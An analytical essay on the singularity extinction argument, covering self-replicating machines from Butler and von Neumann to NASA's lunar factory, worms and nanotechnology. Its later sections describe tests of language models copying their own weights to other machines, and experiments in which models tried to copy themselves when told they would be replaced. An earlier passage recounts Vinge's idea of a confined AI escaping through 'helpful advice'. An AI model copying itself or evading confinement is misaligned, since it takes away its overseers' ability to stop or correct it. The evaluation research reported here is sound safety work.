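# The Singularity as an Extinction Scenario, and the Practical Problem of Controlling Intelligent Machines

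## The extinction argument and the objection to it

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which machines improve themselves so fast that humans can no longer foresee or steer events. Writers have imagined many futures beyond that point, and in some of them humans are extinct. Proponents of the extinction argument expect this outcome because they think machines that can copy and improve themselves will evolve beyond human control. Critics reply that engineers face a more immediate task, controlling robots that keep learning and changing while they work among people.

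*Machine Self-awareness*, a short article by the journalist Larry Greenemeier published by Scientific American in June 2010, contains material for both positions. Will Wright, who created the Sims games and co-founded a robotics workshop, expresses the fear. He reasons that once a machine understands its own construction, it can design an improvement to itself. The improvements appear in later generations, and a machine generation may last only a few hours. In his summary, self-awareness leads to self-replication, which leads to better machines made without human involvement. Wright says that "all bets are off" once people share the planet with a superintelligence, and asks whether the dinosaurs should have passed laws against the growth of mammals, but he stops short of predicting extinction.

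The other side starts from a point made by Hod Lipson, an engineer then at Cornell University, although he does not argue against Wright. Lipson says that the less people can foresee, the more they need machines that adapt and decide for themselves. On this account, engineers leave the most decisions to the machine in the conditions they could not test beforehand. This is a problem of control even without copying or superintelligence. Lipson also says that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure a human, "assume that you program the robot", so they become hard to apply once robots program one another.

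Selmer Bringsjord, a logician at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, is calmer than either. He says that machines follow the logic of their programs, and that people who use AI responsibly can control the future. He makes one exception, for enhanced intelligence that somebody secretly puts into a weapon. His argument applies to a robot whose programmers wrote out its behaviour line by line. It applies less well to Lipson's adapting machines, because although the program determines how they learn, much of what they learn depends on their surroundings.

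### Learning, evolving, redesigning

Self-replication means that a machine or program makes a working copy of itself that can also copy itself. *Self-Reproducing Machines*, the opening chapter of a history of the subject, defines it more strictly for physical machines. The machine, or a whole manufacturing plant, must collect and process the raw materials and then build the copy, within a defined range of environments. The condition about environments matters because a machine always depends partly on its surroundings to reproduce.

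An adaptive robot has learned its behaviour and may keep changing it once in use. It need not replicate. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or limit a machine system. Its scale ranges from one robot arm that does not respond to its stop button to a population of programs that nobody can delete.

Wright's chain fails to distinguish three processes that call for different kinds of control. A robot that learns adjusts its own settings from experience, and what it learned is lost when its owner scraps it, unless somebody has saved those settings. People control this kind of learning by limiting what one machine may change about itself. A population evolves when its members differ, pass their differences on, and leave more or fewer descendants because of them, even if no member learns anything. Controlling evolution therefore requires controlling reproduction. A system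 that redesigns itself works out a change in advance and builds it in, as an engineer would. To control self-redesign, people have to control the design process, which may involve only one machine at a time.

Machines could combine learning and heredity in ways that animals cannot. *The Next Evolution*, a later chapter of the same history, describes a parent machine that copies the state of its trained "brain" into its offspring. The offspring would inherit what the parent had learned, so a population could change much faster than one that had to wait for beneficial mutations.

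### From Butler's letter to Joy's essay

The idea that machines might breed is older than Darwin's theory of evolution. According to the *Afterword* (2024) to that history, the manufacturing machinery of the Industrial Revolution was enough to prompt it, and Benjamin Disraeli wrote of "machines making machines" in a novel of 1844. Samuel Butler then connected the idea to natural selection in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter he sent to *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, in June 1863. He was farming sheep in New Zealand at the time and signed the letter Cellarius. He wrote that people are creating their own successors, and that human use does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants, so that clocks, for example, might go extinct as watches spread.

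Butler did not expect humans to go the same way. He thought machines would keep people much as people keep horses and dogs, and treat them kindly, because machines would need people to feed them, repair them and deliver their young. He was unsure how long that would last. He wrote that machine reproduction "will remain always in our hands", but a few lines later he allowed that machines might develop reproductive organs, since people had every interest in supplying them. He proposed destroying every machine, and added that if people found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. Scholars still disagree about whether he meant to support Darwin's theory or to criticise it, which makes the letter unreliable as a forecast. But it introduced the idea that machines could gain supremacy through human dependence on them, and later writers kept returning to that idea.

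Alfred Marshall, who later helped found neoclassical economics, worked out a mechanism in "Ye Machine", a paper he gave to a Cambridge discussion club in about 1867. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, the history's chapter on the nineteenth century, reproduces passages from it. Marshall's imaginary robot has sensors, moving parts and a brain made of wheels. When two wheels happen to turn together, the machine links them with a loose band. Each repetition tightens the band, until the motion of one wheel turns the other. Today's researchers would call this associative learning. Marshall then supposed that the machine could build others like itself, with small accidental differences. Those best suited to their environment would find fuel most easily and stay active longest, and natural selection would begin.

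Marshall noted that natural selection "involves only purely mechanical agencies". If he was right, machines could evolve without self-awareness, so the first link in Wright's chain is unnecessary. Marshall also thought that selection might give machines sympathy and moral character, an outcome that most later versions leave out. His paper stayed unpublished until 1994. George Eliot introduced extinction in 1879, when she pictured a planet of unconscious machines that supply, repair and reproduce themselves after humanity has gone.

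Karel Čapek added a motive to the story in *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, the 1920 play that brought the word "robot" into English. People let machine reproduction continue while they could still stop it because too many of them gain from it. Human births have stopped, and the universities petition for limits on robot production, but the company's shareholders refuse. Governments want more robots for their armies, manufacturers order them "like mad", and one of the firm's scientists explains that people would stone anyone who proposed to end the business. When the robots revolt, they outnumber humans by at least a thousand to one, and they issue a proclamation ordering all robots to kill mankind but spare the factories and mines. The firm's managers believe they still hold the secret formula the robots need to make more of their kind, but one manager's wife has already burned the manuscript.

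Science-fiction writers soon imagined machines that design their own offspring. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), a survey of this early literature, lists S. Fowler Wright's *Automata* (1929) and John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932) among the stories that foreshadowed the singularity. The mathematician I. J. Good later argued that each machine could design a more capable successor, a process he called an intelligence explosion. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

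In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge adopted Good's mechanism but not his optimism. He took the word "singularity" from John von Neumann's remark about accelerating progress and used it for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He considered physical extinction "one possibility", and perhaps not the most frightening.

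Vinge's main contribution concerns control. He argued that every advance in automation brings a military or economic advantage, so a country that bans one merely ensures that somebody else gets it first. He also did not expect confinement to work. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, and suggested that over some years the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to escape. He predicted that if the singularity were not going to happen, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because engineers would fail to automate the growing complexity of design.

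Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought these ideas together in *Wired* magazine. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dates his unease to a meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 1998. Kurzweil convinced him that intelligent robots were a near-term possibility, and Joy expected machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 by about 2030. Kurzweil's book also introduced him to a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. In it, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better, until switching them off "would amount to suicide". This happens without anyone surrendering power or any machine seizing it.

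Joy borrowed from the roboticist Hans Moravec an account of how economic competition could drive humans extinct. Moravec compares humans to the marsupials of South America, which northern mammals displaced within a few thousand years after a land bridge formed. In a completely free market, rival robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. This could happen without any robot intending harm. Retellings can easily omit Moravec's qualification that governments could delay this outcome, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robot industries and supporting humans in comfort.

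Joy emphasized self-replication, which he saw as the common danger in robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines because, unlike a bomb that goes off once, they can multiply. His remedy was relinquishment, meaning that societies should give up certain lines of research altogether. His argument is weakest where it moves from a single clever robot to a species of them. He calls it "only a small step" to a robot that can make "evolved copies of itself", but doesn't explain how that step would happen. After a career spent struggling to make software reliable, Joy saw its fragility as grounds for alarm, but it is also a reason to doubt that machines could soon run mines, power stations and factories with no one to repair them.

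### The argument in five steps

Put together from these sources, the extinction argument runs as follows.

1. **Machines copy themselves.** A machine, or a group of machines, builds working copies that can build further copies without human help.
2. **The copies evolve.** They vary, their offspring inherit the variations, and some variants out-reproduce others because of them.
3. **Humans fail to control reproduction.** Perhaps they cannot stop it. Perhaps, as in Čapek's play, they could and choose not to.
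4. **Improvement outruns human response.** More capable generations arrive faster than people can notice the change, agree on a remedy and carry it out.
5. **Humans die out.** Machines kill them, or take the matter and energy on which they live.

All five steps have to happen, so the probability of the whole is a product in which each factor assumes the steps before it:

P(extinction by this route) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4)

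If every factor is 0.8, the product is about 0.33, and if every factor is 0.5, it is about 0.03. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, and they show how quickly the combined probability can fall even when each step is plausible.

The same arithmetic can make the danger look too small, because the steps support one another. If selection favours machines that evade human limits, step 2 makes step 3 more likely, and a species that has lost at steps 3 and 4 has little means of resisting step 5. Other processes could also lead to the same outcome. Good's intelligence explosion requires only one machine that designs the next, without a growing population or natural selection. Kaczynski's drift into dependence could happen slowly, with machines that human workers build in ordinary factories. Refuting step 1 or step 2 therefore defeats only the evolutionary version of the argument.

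Step 5 has the least support among these authors. Butler stopped at domestication, and Vinge listed extinction as one of several bad outcomes. People who had lost control of machines might survive as dependants for a very long time. That would be a catastrophe by most standards, but it would not be extinction, and the two claims need separate evidence.

### Improbable, or less urgent?

The objection to this argument has two versions, which people often confuse. The first is that the scenario is improbable, because one of the five steps fails or the probability of all five together is tiny. The second is that a different problem is more urgent, whatever the odds of extinction. Bringsjord's remarks in Scientific American support the first version, and Lipson's observation about foresight can be used to support the second.

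Neither claim implies the other. The probability of extinction depends on facts about machines and people, while its urgency also depends on how soon the harm would come, how much present work would reduce it, and what people lose by waiting. Someone can repair a leaking gas pipe before building a flood wall without believing that floods never happen. A one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction could justify a great deal of effort, and a probable disaster a century away might reasonably wait if nobody yet knew of anything useful to do about it.

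The case from urgency is most persuasive when the critic concedes that all five steps might happen. The practical control problem, the task of keeping adaptive robots safe, correctable and accountable in ordinary use, can arise without any of them. It takes only one robot that has learned something its makers did not foresee and one person standing near it. Failures on that scale leave survivors and evidence, so engineers can correct their methods, whereas extinction would allow no second attempt. Work on the practical problem should also be useful whether or not the five steps happen, since people who cannot dependably stop one learning robot have little hope of stopping a self-replicating population of them. A public that watches for machines to "wake up" is watching for something that would not help a factory engineer judge whether a robot arm is about to strike a worker.

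A defender of the extinction argument can accept most of this and still deny that it settles which work should come first. Stop buttons and speed limits work well on a machine that is not looking for a way around them, but Vinge's prisoner is looking for one and thinks faster than the guards. Practice on ordinary robots may therefore teach engineers little about that case. Joy adds that people could see the last step of the atomic bomb project coming because it was large and hard, but he thinks the breakthrough to self-replication in the wild "could come suddenly". If he is right, a society that waits for clear warning may wait too long. The strength of this point depends heavily on step 1, because people would still have a way to stop the growth of a robot population that needs human factories for its chips and motors.

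## How machines could copy themselves

The extinction argument begins with machines that copy themselves. In lectures in 1948 and 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann showed that such machines are logically possible, answering two objections. The first was that a machine can only make things simpler than itself, as a car factory does. The second was that the machine would have to work from a complete description of itself. Since that description is part of the machine, it would need to contain a description of the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann's logic still stands, and the remaining difficulties are in engineering and supply.

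### Von Neumann's design

Von Neumann pictured a machine with three working units and a tape, floating on a surface among an unlimited supply of loose parts. The parts were simple: girders, "muscles" that contract, tools that join pieces, tools that cut them apart, and a few kinds of elements that pass signals. The machine catches whatever drifts against it, tests it, and drops it if the next step needs a different part.

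- The **constructor**, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from the loose parts.
- The **copier**, B, duplicates a description without acting on anything in it.
- The **controller**, C, switches the other two on in the right order and releases the finished product.
- The **description**, which von Neumann wrote as φ(X), is a tape that lists the steps for building machine X.

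Now let X be the machine itself, so that the tape carries φ(A + B + C). The controller first starts the copier, which duplicates the tape. It then starts the constructor, which follows the instructions on one tape and builds a new constructor, copier and controller. Finally it attaches the other tape to the new machine, switches it on and cuts it loose. In symbols:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) → 2 × [(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)]

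In von Neumann's own account, the constructor uses up a tape as it reads it. The copier must therefore turn the original tape into three, so that the constructor can build from one and the parent and offspring can each keep one.

Using the tape twice, first as instructions to follow and then as a pattern to copy, avoids the endless regress. If the constructor only followed the instructions, it would build a second machine with no tape, and that machine could not reproduce. The designer could add instructions for making the tape, but they would make the tape longer, and the added length would need instructions of its own. The copier needs no description of the tape because it duplicates the tape mark by mark. *From Idea to Reality*, the chapter on the mid-twentieth century in the history of self-reproducing machines, identifies this dual use as the fundamental feature of the design. Living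 cells use DNA in much the same way. They follow its instructions to build proteins, and before dividing they copy it without following the instructions. Von Neumann worked out the logic several years before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

A machine might instead inspect its own body and copy what it finds. Von Neumann thought this would be much harder than using a tape. A tape has a beginning and an end, but the parts of a solid machine connect in every direction, so it is difficult for the machine to keep track of which ones it has already inspected.

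The design is also a counterexample to the argument about cars and factories. If the tape describes A + B + C + D, where D is any other device, the machine produces D along with its offspring. D can be as complicated as the tape has room to describe. Von Neumann suspected that machines can make equal or better machines only above some threshold of complexity, which he never specified. Below it, they make only simpler ones.

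He then worked out a second version in full detail, on an endless grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to its own state and those of its four neighbours. One machine with its tape would cover about 200,000 squares, far more than any computer of the 1950s could handle. The first working implementation came some forty years later. Pesavento, in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, built it by giving a universal constructor its own description and the ability to copy that description. A universal constructor can build anything its parts allow, which is far more than a self-copying machine needs. A critic quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of physical designs, calls a universal constructor "absurdly overkill" if copying is the only aim. So the figure of 200,000 squares is a poor guide to how complicated a self-copying machine must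 be.

Neither version deals with fuel, wear or damage. On the grid, new parts come out of nothing, and on the floating surface they drift by ready to use. Von Neumann knew that the choice of parts could eliminate the problem. The NASA study described below gives the example of a robot that copies itself by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. This robot does reproduce in a sense, but nearly all the work went into making the parts it was given. The same may be true of every self-copying machine built so far.

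### What closure means

A self-replicating system's closure is the share of its parts, materials and energy that it can supply without outside help. Engineers began studying closure seriously in the summer of 1980, when a team at the University of Santa Clara designed a self-copying lunar factory for NASA. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) presents the results. The team didn't build anything, but its work remains the most thorough attempt to specify what such a factory would contain.

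The plan starts with a 100-tonne "seed", roughly the payload of four Apollo missions. Robots level the ground, melt lunar soil into a floor of basalt slabs, and set up a disc of machinery 120 metres across under a roof of solar cells. Mining robots dig soil from a pit around the edge. A chemical plant extracts elements from the soil, a fabrication section casts and cuts parts, and an assembly section puts them together into more factory. The team assumed that the seed could make its own weight in components in one working year, and estimated that such a seed would have to weigh between 63 and 146 tonnes and would need between 0.47 and 11.5 megawatts of power. Freitas and Gilbreath call these estimates crude, and those for the fabrication section alone range from 137 kilograms to over 20 tonnes.

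A factory has to achieve closure in matter, energy and information. It must be able to handle all the materials in itself, power the work, and direct it. Within each of these it has to make every kind of thing it needs, in sufficient quantity, and fast enough. The factory will at first lack machines for some of its own parts, so the designers add them, and the new machines contain parts that need further machines. Whether this ever ends depends on an average. Suppose a design starts with n kinds of part, and making each kind calls for r further kinds. The full list is then

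n + nr + nr² + nr³ + …

which adds up to n / (1 − r) if r is below 1, and grows without limit otherwise. A design with 1,000 kinds of part would need 2,000 in all if r were 0.5, and 10,000 if it were 0.9. The team argued that r must eventually fall below 1, because the world contains a finite number of kinds of machine and people already make all of them with other machines. That shows that the whole industrial economy has closure, with humans in it. It leaves open how small a closed system can be, and the team admitted that nobody knew.

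Materials pose a similar difficulty. Because some elements are rare on the Moon, the team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of product. A factory designed to use only 18 elements would need 45 kilograms, while one that used 84, as American industry did in the 1970s, would need 2,984. A 100-tonne copy would therefore require 4,500 tonnes of soil in the first case and nearly 300,000 in the second. Yet all the designs passed 90% closure with between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. The last 10% requires between ten and a thousand times as much soil as the rest because it consists of rare elements that the product needs only in traces.

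The team therefore advised stopping at 90 or 95% and shipping the rest from Earth. It called these imports "vitamin parts", since animals also need small amounts of substances that they cannot make. The likely imports were microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Earlier studies had estimated achievable closure at 90 to 96%, but for space factories that made other products and did not copy themselves. Closure is harder for a factory that has to reproduce its own chip-making equipment, so 96% is probably optimistic for the technology of that time.

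### How fast a population could grow

If every machine makes one copy of itself in time T and no machine breaks down, the population doubles in each period:

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

Here N₀ is the starting number, t is the elapsed time and T is the doubling time. The same formula works for total mass. A 100-tonne factory that doubles every year weighs 200 tonnes after one year and about 100,000 tonnes after ten. To reach a billion tonnes, it would have to grow by a factor of ten million, which takes log₂(10,000,000) ≈ 23.3 doublings, or a little over 23 years.

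Next, suppose that closure is 96% and that the other 4% of every copy comes from outside.

| Years | Total mass (tonnes) | Parts imported so far (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 4 |
| 10 | 102,400 | about 4,100 |
| 20 | about 105 million | about 4.2 million |
| 23.3 | 1 billion | about 40 million |

Half of the 40 million tonnes would have to arrive during the final year. Whoever supplies these parts could slow the factory's growth without stopping deliveries entirely. If a supplier can deliver at most m tonnes a year, a factory with closure c can add at most m / (1 − c) tonnes a year. With 96% closure, limiting imports to 1,000 tonnes a year caps growth at 25,000 tonnes a year. The factory would keep doubling for about eight years and then grow linearly, taking some 40,000 years to reach a billion tonnes.

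The brake weakens as closure approaches 100%. At 99.9%, the same 1,000 tonnes would allow a million tonnes of growth a year, and at 100% the supplier can no longer limit growth. A stockpile delays the effect of a cut-off, and a second supplier may cancel it. The supplier also has to be willing to stop shipping. In Čapek's play, the shareholders could have stopped the robot factory but voted not to, and a company that earns money on every imported chip would have the same reason to keep shipping.

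Freitas and Gilbreath give a far more dramatic growth figure, which people should read with care. They write that the lunar factory could reach an output of over 4 billion tonnes a year after 18 years, roughly the whole industrial output of humanity. Simple doubling gives 13 million. The difference comes from an assumption that all existing factories cooperate on one copy at a time, so that N factories finish it in 1/N of a year and the newcomer starts contributing at once. The time to reach N factories is then

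T = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

and the population multiplies by about 2.72 each year instead of 2. This is the same effect as continuous compounding in a bank account. It assumes that thousands of factories can divide one building job among themselves with no delay, which no construction manager would believe. The 18 years are also working years. In the accompanying table each takes two calendar years, presumably because solar-powered machines stand idle through the two-week lunar night, so the billions of tonnes would arrive after 36 years.

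Geometry also limits growth. When factories spread across a plane, the ones in the middle are eventually surrounded, and two participants in the study calculated that growth would then slow from exponential to proportional to the square of time. The team replied that the outer factories could pass materials inward. Even so, about 3 billion seeds would cover the entire Moon, and a population that doubles each generation would reach that number in fewer than 32 generations. Exponential growth of machines always levels off eventually, so the danger depends on how much damage they do before then and whether people can curb their growth sooner.

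### What people have built

The lunar team proposed a test programme in four phases, which are also a good way to assess real machines. In Phase A, a robot assembles a copy of itself from finished parts, copies its program into the new robot and switches it on. The new robot must then build another copy to show that it can also reproduce. The team called this the fertility test. In Phase B, the robot also makes other products. In Phase C, it receives only metal bars, sheets and ingots and has to make the parts. In Phase D, it receives only soil and ore.

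The best-known physical demonstration achieved part of Phase A. In 2005 Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell built robots from identical cubes, called Molecubes, about ten centimetres wide. Each cube contains a motor, magnets and a small processor, and its two halves can swivel. A tower of four cubes bent over, picked up new cubes from fixed feeding points and stacked them into a second tower in about two and a half minutes. The half-built copy helped to finish itself, because the parent could not reach over something of its own height. The robot copied only the arrangement of the four cubes. People supplied the cubes, with motors and processors already inside, and placed them at the feeding points. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, point out that the replica was an identical copy with no genetic code, so a population of such robots could not evolve.

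Von Neumann's point about the choice of parts applies strongly to the Molecubes. If a cube counts as a single part, the robot has only four parts, and all the difficult manufacturing happened before the experiment began. The demonstration showed that a machine can physically assemble a copy of itself, but it did not address parts closure.

In 2021, Kriegman, Bongard and colleagues achieved more generations of copying with xenobots, small clumps of frog embryo cells that swim by beating tiny hairs. When the researchers put xenobots into a dish of loose frog cells, the xenobots pushed the cells into piles. Piles that were large enough developed over several days into new swimming clumps, which could push more cells together. Ordinary round xenobots soon stopped producing offspring. The researchers then used a computer search to find a better shape, which resembled an open mouth and kept the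 process going for up to four generations.

The xenobots in the experiment only swept living cells into a heap. Each cell already contained machinery for making proteins, using stored energy, sticking to its neighbours and growing hairs. Journalists reported the result as the arrival of self-replicating robots, but a xenobot carries no description of itself in von Neumann's sense, because the researchers carved the shape that worked best and the offspring did not inherit it. The copying stops unless a laboratory supplies fresh cells.

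The RepRap project, which the engineer Adrian Bowyer started in Britain in 2005, designed a cheap 3D printer that can print many of its own plastic parts. People have since built large numbers of these printers and their descendants. Closure is only partial, because the user has to buy the motors, electronics and metal rods and bolt the machine together by hand. Eiben and colleagues wrote in 2021 that no 3D printer could make a complete robot with its processor, battery, sensors and motors. Projects that breed robots therefore use an industrial arm to attach ready-made components to printed bodies. These components are much the same as NASA's vitamin parts of forty years earlier. The assembly usually happens in one fixed installation, where people can also control reproduction.

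More recent work has tended towards growth and repair. In 2025 Philippe Wyder, Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University described robots made of bars with magnetic ends. The bars crawl, join into triangles and pyramids, and add bars that they find or take from other robots. One pyramid attached an extra bar, used it like a walking stick, and moved downhill about two-thirds faster. The group calls this process robot metabolism. The lunar team would call it growth, which adds mass to one machine, rather than replication, which produces a second machine. Each bar comes from a workshop with its motors, battery and electronics already installed.

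None of these systems has entered Phase C. *The Next Evolution* attributes this to a lack of production closure, in which a machine makes all of its own components, and material closure, in which it gathers all of its raw materials from its surroundings. The chapter describes 3D printing as progress toward production closure, but calls material closure "a distant dream" for a physical machine that can also manufacture other things. It predicts large self-copying machines within several decades if somebody funds them, most likely for use in space. It rates large machines that both copy themselves and evolve as the kind least likely to appear soon.

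That is reassuring about step 1 for robots, but it would be less so if existing factories became much more automated, because robots don't need closure of their own if they can use ours. Freitas and Gilbreath describe an industrial nation as a self-replicating organism of people and machines in which the machines take over more of the work with each generation. They thought it highly unlikely that people would be removed completely in the near term, since some tasks would resist automation and people would want to keep deciding what to make. On this path, closure rises across the whole economy without anyone building a seed factory, and the vitamin is the work that people still do.

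### Runaway nanomachines

Very small machines might escape the supply problem, because the materials they need could be all around them. The engineer K. Eric Drexler made this idea famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined a replicator, a machine built to molecular precision that assembles a copy of itself from chemicals in about a thousand seconds. If every copy did the same, there would be about 68 billion replicators after ten hours. They would weigh a tonne in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two. Drexler added that the chemicals would run out long before then, but he worried that machines sturdy enough to feed on living things could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust. People called the result "grey goo", and it became one of the main reasons for Bill Joy's alarm.

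The two-day estimate leaves out heat. Robert Freitas, who had co-edited the lunar study, worked through the physical limits in 2000. Converting living matter into machinery takes energy, which ends up as heat. Freitas assumed about 100 megajoules per kilogram and found that replicators working slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need some 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster ones would produce more heat and could be detected sooner. He concluded that people who kept watch would have time to respond. His calculation lengthens the timescale from two days to 20 months but doesn't rule out the scenario, and his conclusion depends on somebody monitoring for the heat and having a defence ready when it appears.

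Drexler later moved away from the idea of runaway replicators. In a 2004 article on safe exponential manufacturing, he and Chris Phoenix argued that nobody who wants molecular manufacturing has a reason to build a free-roaming replicator. A desktop factory could do the work with machinery fixed in place, using purified chemicals and instructions from outside. Such a factory could make the parts of a second factory, so production could still grow exponentially. The factories could not run wild because they would depend on those outside supplies. A replicator that fed itself from its surroundings would need many more abilities, including finding food, digesting it and moving about, and an engineer would have to add each of them on purpose. Phoenix and Drexler therefore considered an accidental runaway implausible. They did not rule out that someone might build a runaway replicator deliberately,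 but thought that other abuses of the technology, especially new weapons, deserved attention first.

The desktop factory is safe because it lacks full closure, since its designers deliberately make it depend on a feedstock that doesn't occur in nature. Bacteria show that a microscopic system can copy itself with full closure in water and sugar, so physics alone doesn't rule out the danger. *The Next Evolution* therefore expresses more concern about small self-copying systems than large ones. Molecular systems can get energy and raw materials more easily, and the paper predicts that the next real progress in physical self-copying will come at that scale.

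### Programs that copy themselves

Software had a head start because copying is easy on a computer. A program can duplicate itself by having the operating system write the same bytes in a second place, without mining materials or assembling parts. The computer supplies the memory, electricity and processor. According to *From Idea to Reality*, the mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli ran the first experiments of this kind at Princeton in 1953, with numbers that copied themselves along a row of memory cells. A program is an extreme case of the robot with the fuse. Its closure is close to zero, since it makes no computers and generates no power. But people have already built and plugged in billions of computers, and a program can reach many of them.

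Computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine over a network, have already shown how self-copying software can escape its author's control. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that was meant to spread quietly. To limit its reproduction, he had it check whether a computer already had a copy. He feared that administrators would defeat the worm by setting their machines to report a copy falsely, so he made it install itself one time in seven even when a copy was reported. That rate was far too high, and copies piled up on the same computers until they slowed to a crawl. The worm is usually estimated to have reached about 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time.

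The Slammer worm of January 2003 shows the speed of the process. It was 376 bytes long, shorter than this paragraph, and in its first minute the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. At that rate one copy becomes 65,000 in 16 doublings, or a little over two minutes. In fact it took about ten minutes to reach most of the 75,000 or so vulnerable computers that it found. Its copies increasingly hit machines that were already infected, and their traffic choked the network. Growth of this kind follows the logistic equation

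dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

where K is the number of machines the worm can infect and r sets the early pace. When N is small the population doubles steadily, and as N approaches K the growth stops. Nobody could have organised a response within ten minutes. What limited Slammer was K, and K could have been much smaller, because Microsoft had published a repair for the flaw six months earlier and many owners had not installed it. Cleaning up was easy by comparison. The worm lived only in working memory, so restarting a computer removed it, and the repair kept it out.

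Worms therefore satisfy step 1 of the argument within their own environment, and have done so for decades without threatening human survival. Their copies are identical or differ only in ways a programmer specified in advance. People wrote the new and better worms, whereas in simulated worlds such as Tierra, copying errors produced inherited variation. Worms can still do physical harm. *The Next Evolution* cites Stuxnet, which investigators believe damaged equipment at Iran's uranium enrichment plant, and ranks malicious or runaway software as the most pressing near-term risk from self-copying machines of any kind.

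Unlike a worm, an AI system that could copy itself could look for a new route when the first one closed. Copying a language model means copying its weights, the billions of numbers that hold what it learned in training, to another computer along with the software that runs them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the separate skills this would take, and reported that success rates on its replication tests rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. The tests were controlled and simplified, and the institute considered models unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to get past security measures and remain unnoticed.

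The meaning of such percentages depends on the scoring. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) summarise RepliBench, the institute's published test suite, in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The suite covers obtaining resources, getting hold of the weights, setting up the model on new computers, and staying in operation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. That score counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on only 7% of single attempts will reach 50% by this measure. RepliBench also tests each skill separately, whereas a model copying itself would need all of them in sequence, and a failure at any stage would end the attempt.

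By May 2026, Air and colleagues had joined the stages together. They report that openly available models produced working copies of themselves on other test machines in up to a third of the attempts the models did not refuse, and that some copies made further copies. The paper distinguishes ability from inclination and measures only ability. It cites earlier experiments on inclination, in which models sometimes tried to copy themselves when researchers told them they would be replaced or put them under other pressure. Those experiments show that models can behave this way in a staged situation, but give little idea of how often they would do so elsewhere.

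Copying the file is the easy part, because the copy then needs somewhere to run. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills

10¹² parameters × 1 byte = 10¹² bytes ≈ 1 terabyte

and the whole terabyte should sit in the fast memory of specialised chips if the model is to work at a useful speed. The H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes. The model would need at least 13 of them, linked together, before counting the extra memory it uses while working. Slammer could live on any computer that ran one common database program. A very large model can live only in places that hold racks of expensive chips, whose owners pay for the electricity and usually notice when somebody else is using them. In the logistic equation, K is small. Each new copy also takes chips away from paying customers, which gives the owners a reason to look.

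This limit depends on the size of the model, and the size needed for any given level of ability is falling. A model with 27 billion parameters at one byte each takes up 27 gigabytes, which fits on a single H100 with room to spare, and storing each parameter in half a byte halves that. Newer chips hold several times as much as an H100. If models that fit on one chip become good enough to find and keep their own hosts, K rises from a few thousand well-guarded clusters towards the number of individual AI chips in the world. Even then, the copies could not make more chips, which still requires mines, chemical plants and chip factories with people working at every stage. If the programs could no longer get new chips, they would have to run on the hardware already installed until it wore out.

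## When copying becomes evolution

The Slammer worm multiplied without evolving, because its last copy was identical to its first. However long it had gone on, no later version would have got past Microsoft's repair. Step 2 of the extinction argument therefore needs more than copying. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), begin from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin stated in 1970:

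- **Variation:** the members of a population differ from one another.
- **Differences in reproduction:** some kinds survive and multiply more than others.
- **Inheritance:** offspring resemble their parents in the traits that affect how many descendants they leave.

An evolvable machine is one whose copies meet all three. A single program that copies itself exactly never meets the condition of variation, and Boudry and Friederich put most computer viruses in this class. If the population is mixed at the start, selection can work for a while even with exact copying. The neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the rule, a version of a theorem that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. If fitness means the number of offspring, then from one generation to the next

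change in mean fitness = variance of fitness / mean fitness

Suppose half the programs leave three copies each and half leave one. The mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so the mean rises by 0.5, to 2.5. A generation later it reaches 2.8, and then it slowly approaches 3. By that time almost every program leaves three copies and the variance is close to zero. Selection can barely raise the mean any further, because exact copying can spread the best program already present but cannot produce a better one.

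Like Slammer, a language model that copies its weights to another computer produces an identical copy. The model can evolve only if something changes the copies and those changes persist, for example when somebody retrains one copy, or when an agent rewrites its own instructions and passes them on.

### The error limit

Random copying errors are the simplest source of variation, but a lineage can survive only so many of them. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit in 1971. Take a program of L symbols, and let u be the chance that any one symbol comes out wrong in a copy. The chance of a perfect copy is

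(1 − u)^L ≈ e^(−uL)

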